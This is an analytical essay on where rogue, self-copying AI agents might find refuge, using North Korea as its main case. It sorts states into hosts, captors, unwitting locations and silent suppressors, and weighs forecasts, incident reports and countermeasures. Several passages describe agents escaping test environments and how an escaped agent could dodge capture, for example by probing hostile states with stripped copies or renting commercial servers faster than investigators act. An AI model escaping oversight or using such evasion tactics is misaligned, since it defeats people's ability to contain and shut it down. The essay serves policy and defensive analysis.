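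The friendly jurisdiction in this argument does little for the program beyond selling a charter, usually without finding out who controls the company. The charter gives the program a useful legal identity elsewhere, but it doesn't stop anyone from unplugging the server it runs on. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize any assets and operations that remain on its soil, and a server is one of those assets. North Korea would be close to useless as a seller of charters, since few banks would open an account for a company registered in Pyongyang.

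### The forecast for November 2026

In Alvin Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline, an offshoot of *AI 2027*, rogue AIs find refuge in some countries by being welcomed as workers rather than by registering companies. The scenario is specific enough to check, since its first wave of rogue AIs begins in mid-2026, when somebody releases the weights of a capable enough model, and reaches about 100,000 running copies by November.

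Of these agents, 70 per cent earn money, 20 per cent wage cyberwarfare for states, 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent are destructive. Most of the earners send money to the people who launched them. Excluding those earners and the agents that fight for states, fewer than 45,000 would come close to being ownerless in the narrower sense.

Nothing like that number has turned up. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September in which agents got out of their test environments, and called the word "rogue" misleading. In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) distinguished four kinds of event. Agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own, but a full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside were still hypothetical. The best-known case, the Hugging Face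 break-in, involved agents that had an owner. METR's president also discussed it in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

Perhaps the agents are there and nobody has noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, and OpenAI's slowness to recognise its own agents supports her. But 100,000 is a lot to miss. Suppose each agent had only a one-in-10,000 chance of public identification by November. Ten identifications would be the average, and the chance of none would be:

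$$e^{-10} \approx 0.005\%$$

That figure holds only if the agents hide independently. If most of them descended from one ancestor with a very good method of hiding, none might come to light, so the true chance is higher. Even so, the forecast was almost certainly much too high. We can conclude little about a small population from the same reasoning, because a hundred agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposure, would all escape notice more than a third of the time.

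The timing of the capability holds up better. By May 2026 an open-weight model had copied itself across four countries in a test. Ånestrand seems to have been roughly right about when agents could spread but wrong about how many would, probably because agents in the scenario earn enough to support themselves, which real agents have not managed. Countries that shelter agents appear in the scenario only in early 2027, so nobody can check that part yet. Ånestrand also did not set out to forecast every detail from evidence. *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, a comparison of escape scenarios written to inform the Timeline, says that it does not try to judge which is most plausible.

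### From refusing to help to giving shelter

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) discusses uncooperative states for a different reason. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting dangerous AI development, which would require them to know where the world's AI chips are. Diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refused to take part, but the scheme would fail if those states held enough untracked chips.

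For that purpose, Pyongyang's view of ownerless agents hardly matters, because a hidden chip is a problem whoever uses it. Barnett separately warns that a dangerous model able to run and copy itself without people could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. He doesn't claim that uncooperative states would protect such a model, and the two warnings don't establish that without a further argument.

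North Korea could refuse to help by ignoring a letter, but sheltering the agent would take many further decisions. Officials would have to leave its keys alone, keep supplying electricity, and accept the blame if it stole from a bank in Shanghai. They would have to keep doing this after their own engineers had learned to run a copy.

The Timeline illustrates how this can go wrong for an agent. In early 2027, a server rental company notices that some customers are probably copies of Agent-2, the scenario's leading American model, acting alone. Reporting them would probably mean confiscation without compensation, so the company, or one employee, uses its access to the machines to extract the weights and sells access to the weights on the dark web.

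The company refuses to help the authorities and also betrays the rogue AI it hosts. Ånestrand gives it a believable motive, since the AI's weights are worth more than the rent. The countries that "embrace" rogue labour have the same opportunity to take the weights and, unlike the company, don't have to fear the courts. The summary doesn't explain why they would settle for the labour instead.

A country that wanted to attract many agents might leave the first ones alone to build a reputation, as a tax haven does. This would work best for a country with plenty of computing power to rent, many agents that might come and a record of respecting foreign property, and North Korea has none of these.

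### Four kinds of uncooperative state

Models would be more accurate if they replaced the single category of refuge with four kinds of state, distinguished by what happens to a copy of the agent after it gets in.

Only a *willing host* is a haven. A *captor* puts the copy to work or stores it for later. An *unwitting location* has an agent running on its territory without the government's knowledge, perhaps because a manager is hiding it. A *silent suppressor* deletes the copy without telling outsiders.

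A country can change from one kind to another, and most countries with an undiscovered agent will do so when an official finds it. Some governments don't fit these kinds well, because they don't knowingly host an agent but also avoid finding out whether they do. LoPucki describes American states that compete to sell company charters by asking few questions, and a country could sell server space the same way.

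The evidence suggests that North Korea would most likely be a captor if its leadership found out about an agent, and that an agent would be most likely to last there undetected, with the country as an unwitting location. Buying stolen data from an agent in another country would not make a regime any of the four kinds of host, because the regime would not be sheltering a copy.

### Ten states

Suppose ten states refuse to cooperate, and a copy of the agent reaches a machine in each. In a simple refuge model, that makes ten refuges. The table compares two other sets of assumptions, which differ only in that 50 percentage points of probability move from hosting to capture. All the probabilities are invented, though the 5 per cent for hosting matches the rough judgement about North Korea.

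| | Mostly hosts | Mostly captors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a state is a willing host | 55% | 5% |
| Captor | 10% | 60% |
| Unwitting location | 15% | 15% |
| Silent suppressor | 20% | 20% |
| Expected places where the agent still runs on its own terms | 7 | 2 |
| Expected places where a copy survives in any form | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of at least one willing host | Over 99% | 40% |

When most of the states are captors, the expected number of refuges falls from seven to two. Of those two, 1.5 are places that shelter the agent only until the government discovers it. If officials have a 5 per cent chance of finding the agent each month, about 0.8 of the 1.5 would be left after a year, for a total of 1.3 refuges.

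Bayern's point about needing only one jurisdiction holds up better against this than the simple model does. If each of the ten states has a 5 per cent chance of hosting, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one would, so showing that North Korea is a poor candidate doesn't show that no state would host. The 40 per cent figure assumes that the states decide independently, which they might not. All ten might want to host an agent that was useless once captured, the case in which hosting came out best in the payoff model, and none might want to host one that was easy to capture.

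But captors change LoPucki's argument most by making it dangerous for the agent to look for the one host. In the original example, a failed attempt does the agent almost no harm, because a government bans the company and the copies elsewhere carry on. With the captor-heavy numbers, the agent would meet twelve captors for every host, and each would get its weights, any wallet keys it carried and perhaps the addresses of its other copies. An agent aware of this would first send a stripped-down copy with no money, or avoid such states altogether. It might not need them much anyway, since METR judged in a 2024 analysis, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate hidden clusters run by agents with expert hacking skills.

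### Why a captor may be as bad as a host

It should worry outsiders that a copy survives in eight states on average under either set of assumptions in the table. In the captor-heavy case, governments hold six of those copies and have engineers to remove the model's refusals and spies to choose its targets.

This matters most if the agent ran on a model its developer had kept private, because North Korea could run such a model but could not have trained it.

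Outsiders could not confirm that the captor had given the model up. If Pyongyang agreed to delete the weights in return for relief from some US sanctions, it could still keep a copy. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem for this reason. Inspectors can count missiles and visit a reactor, but they can't search every place in Pyongyang where a disk might be hidden. A state that had silently suppressed the model would likewise be unable to prove that it held no copy, even if it wanted to.

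Outsiders can deter a state that controls a captured agent more easily than they can deter an agent that nobody commands. Kim Jong Un has a palace, a family and an army to lose, so other governments could threaten to retaliate if his captured agent attacked a power grid. If he merely hosted the agent, they would have to threaten him over actions he might be unable to prevent. A captor may therefore be preferable to a host if the agent is only moderately dangerous. But if the agent could escape its captor's control, outsiders would risk attacks ordered by the state as well as attacks by an agent that nobody commands, because the state would resist any attempt to remove the agent until it was too late.

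North Korea is hard to deter. Barnett notes that leaders may be unwilling to commit to using force even when a plan to restrain AI depends on it, though he thinks leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably follow through. Using force against North Korea would also risk nuclear war. Years of sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons, so economic pressure over a hidden disk seems unlikely to work, though pressure from China might be more effective.

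*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone against an agent that had spread worldwide and threatened people on a vast scale. Such an agent would be far more dangerous than one that steals cryptocurrency. Vermeer considers three measures: nuclear explosions in space to destroy electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and special-purpose AI programs that would hunt the agent or use up its computing power. He finds none of them reliable.

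The nuclear option shows that global measures are poorly suited to this problem. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so one or two would cover North Korea. But the weaker part of the pulse could spread over more than a million square kilometres, including much of South Korea and part of China. The walls of a guarded server room would weaken the pulse, and a disk in a safe might well survive. North Korea's leaders would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack, and the country's 2022 law provides for an automatic response to one.

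An internet shutdown would not remove a captured copy that was already offline. Vermeer expects a shutdown only to hinder an agent, and suspects that a clever one might find other routes. He thinks authorities who know which machines the agent is using would do better to cut power to a data centre or region. His study does not cover such local measures, or attempts to deter or coerce. A government can easily cut power in territory it controls. A hostile state, whether host or captor, helps an agent mainly by preventing anyone else from cutting the power there.

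*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a loss-of-control incident into two steps. Containment stops the agent from operating and spreading, even if some copies survive. Neutralisation removes the threat before people turn the networks back on. Other governments might contain an agent without North Korea's help, especially if China and Russia cut the country's internet links, but they could not complete neutralisation while Pyongyang kept a copy. Gruetzemacher says that agents spread across borders will require international coordination, but leaves geopolitics out of the framework.

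### Likelier refuges than North Korea

North Korea is an extreme case, and conclusions about it probably apply only to states that share three of its features: a leader who tolerates no independent power, security services that reach into most workplaces, and engineers able to take a program apart. A government with all three has the motive and the means to hold a rogue AI captive.

A state with weak control lacks the means to capture an agent. If the state does not control part of its territory, a local commander could shelter an agent there for a share of its income, and the government could do little to stop this. The commander might want to capture the agent but have nobody who knew how. Such places tend to have poor electricity and internet connections, so they would suit one small server better than a large operation.

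Corrupt officials could protect a rogue AI more reliably where the punishment for discovery is mild. An official outside North Korea who takes money to ignore a data centre may risk only his job. He could share the secret with the three or four colleagues needed to keep it, and the arrangement might last for years instead of months.

Russia may be a better candidate for hosting a rogue AI than North Korea, even though its engineers are stronger. It already contains independent criminals who earn money abroad, such as the Qilin ransomware gang, which leases its tools to North Korean hackers. But Moscow may not tolerate an AI agent as it does these criminals, because its agencies could copy the software, while a gang's members are harder to replace.

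Commercial hosting is probably the likeliest refuge, and it doesn't require a hostile government. An agent with some cryptocurrency needs only a company that rents out servers without asking who the customer is. In the Timeline, such companies fight identity checks because rogue AIs are good customers. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and Barnett adds that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. An agent would find far more machines, better connections and less scrutiny from state security in these countries than in North Korea.

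These companies would usually obey a court order, so none of them is a haven, but an agent doesn't need one if it can rent a new server faster than investigators can shut down the old one. If this is right, identity checks on people who rent powerful servers would remove more refuges than pressure on North Korea would.

### Signs that would tell the four kinds apart

Outsiders may see the agent's network traffic, its money moving on public ledgers, and what happens to the people around it, but they will rarely see the server it runs on.

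| Kind of state | Traffic and behaviour | Money | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing host | Continues after a public accusation; sometimes attacks targets the state would rather leave alone | A regular share goes to state wallets, and the rest pays for the agent's own machines abroad | Defends the agent or denies everything, with no arrests |
| Captor | Stops for weeks or months, then resumes against the state's usual targets; copies abroad cut contact | Everything goes to state wallets | Silence, perhaps promotions in a hacking unit |
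| Unwitting location | Small and irregular; stops soon after an accusation or a tip-off | Bypasses the wallets of state agencies, or reaches only one unit | Surprise, then arrests or a purge |
| Silent suppressor | Stops and does not resume | Stops; money in wallets abroad may still move | No answer to foreign requests, perhaps punishment of managers |

If the agent disobeyed the regime and kept running, that would be the best evidence that someone was sheltering it. For example, if it robbed a Chinese bank, embarrassed Pyongyang and was still running from the same network a month later, somebody powerful was probably protecting it. One such case would not be enough, because state hackers also make mistakes.

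A captor and a silent suppressor look identical at first, since both begin by unplugging the machine. Take the captor-heavy numbers from the ten-state example, in which captors outnumber suppressors by three to one, and suppose half of all captors put their copy to use within six months. If six months pass with no sign of it, the chance that the state is a captor drops from 75 per cent to:

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.5}{0.60 \times 0.5 + 0.20} = 60\%$$

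Half a year of silence should reassure outsiders only a little, because a captor that kept the copy on a disconnected machine to search for software flaws might never reveal it. The only sign might be a run of unusually good attacks by the captor's hackers, which a better downloaded model could also explain.

When a state is hosting an agent without knowing it, the obvious way to get the agent shut down is to tell the government. That would work in most countries, but in North Korea the Reconnaissance General Bureau would then know which server to seize. Foreign governments might accept that risk to stop an agent running on ordinary open weights. If it ran on a stolen private model, they might do better to say nothing and try to disable the machine themselves.
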